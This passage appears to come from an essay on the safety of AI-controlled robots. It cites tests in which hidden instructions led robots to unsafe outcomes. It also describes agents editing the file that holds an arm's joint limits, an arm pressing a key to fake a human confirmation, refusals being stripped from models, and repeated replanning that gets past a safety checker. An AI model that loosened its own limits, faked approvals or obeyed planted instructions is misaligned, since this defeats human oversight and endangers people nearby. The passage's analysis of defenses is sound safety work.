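People can give a model false information about the circumstances, and Chinese drone pilots already buy fake flight approvals. In Sun and Zhang's tests, hidden instructions in emails, updates and other software led to an unsafe outcome in at least 82% of trials. Zhu and colleagues saw only one such attack succeed against the stronger models, but in the examples they describe, the instructions were on a note or a screen in front of the robot. A digital signature could prove that an approval is genuine, as India once planned for drones, but it can't prove facts about the robot's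 surroundings, such as that a child has left the kitchen.

A model's judgement is also harder to verify than a geofence. Testers can check a geofence by placing a simulated drone on each side of the boundary, but they can't list every kitchen a robot might work in. To be 95% confident that a robot causes harm less than once in 10,000 requests, they would need to test about 30,000 independent requests without a failure. At 245 seconds per request, this would take one robot 85 days of continuous running, and the developer might release a new model before the test ended.

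People's judgement is hard to verify too, but society lets them drive after a short test and then monitors their record. Robots could build up a record much faster, since a thousand of them doing 30 tasks each would complete 30,000 tasks in a day. This is a good argument for gradual release with careful reporting of accidents, but the robots would be building that record in customers' homes. Unlike one driver's bad habit, a mistake in a model is also shared by every robot that runs it.

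Ways of circumventing restrictions can spread at least as easily for robots as they did for drones. One person could remove the refusals from a general-purpose AI model and share the result, as with patched firmware. A patch for DJI firmware worked only on certain DJI drones, but the modified AI model could control many makes of robot. Adapting it to each type of robot would take some effort, though probably not much, given Google's figure of 200 examples.

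An owner can't alter a model that stays on its developer's servers, because the owner has no copy of it. The developer can also correct a weakness for every customer at once. Remote models are therefore better protected against circumvention than any drone or gun described so far. But a robot that depends on one still needs a way to act safely if the connection fails, for example while it is carrying a hot pan.

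Robots run by AI models also differ from drones and guns in that they may look for ways around their own restrictions. A robot's planning model searches for a way to finish its task, and a restriction may be an obstacle. The model may even have access to the restriction. Sun and Zhang describe agents that can edit the file containing a robot arm's limits on speed and joint movement. In one test, a hidden instruction led the agent to change a joint's limit from 320 to 40 degrees, which greatly reduced the arm's reach. The same access could let an agent loosen a limit, and the change would last after the task ended. An arm can also press a key on a computer to give a confirmation that was supposed to come from a person.

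Someone had planted the instructions in those tests. Neither Sun and Zhang nor Zhu and colleagues report a robot loosening a limit on its own initiative to finish a task, so this failure remains possible but has not been observed in these robots.

A robot can get past a checker without any such initiative, because the model proposes another plan whenever the checker rejects one. Wang and colleagues note that repeated attempts may still end in an unsafe plan. For example, if a checker wrongly approves 2% of unsafe plans and its errors are independent, the chance that it approves at least one of ten different unsafe plans is about 18%.

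Engineers can enforce simple limits with a separate controller that the model cannot change, and they can stop the robot after a few rejected plans so that the model can't get around the limits by trying repeatedly. This works for speed and force, which sensors can measure directly. A rule about hot pans and children still depends on a model to recognize the pan and the child, and a limit on retries would sometimes stop the robot when it could have carried the pan safely.
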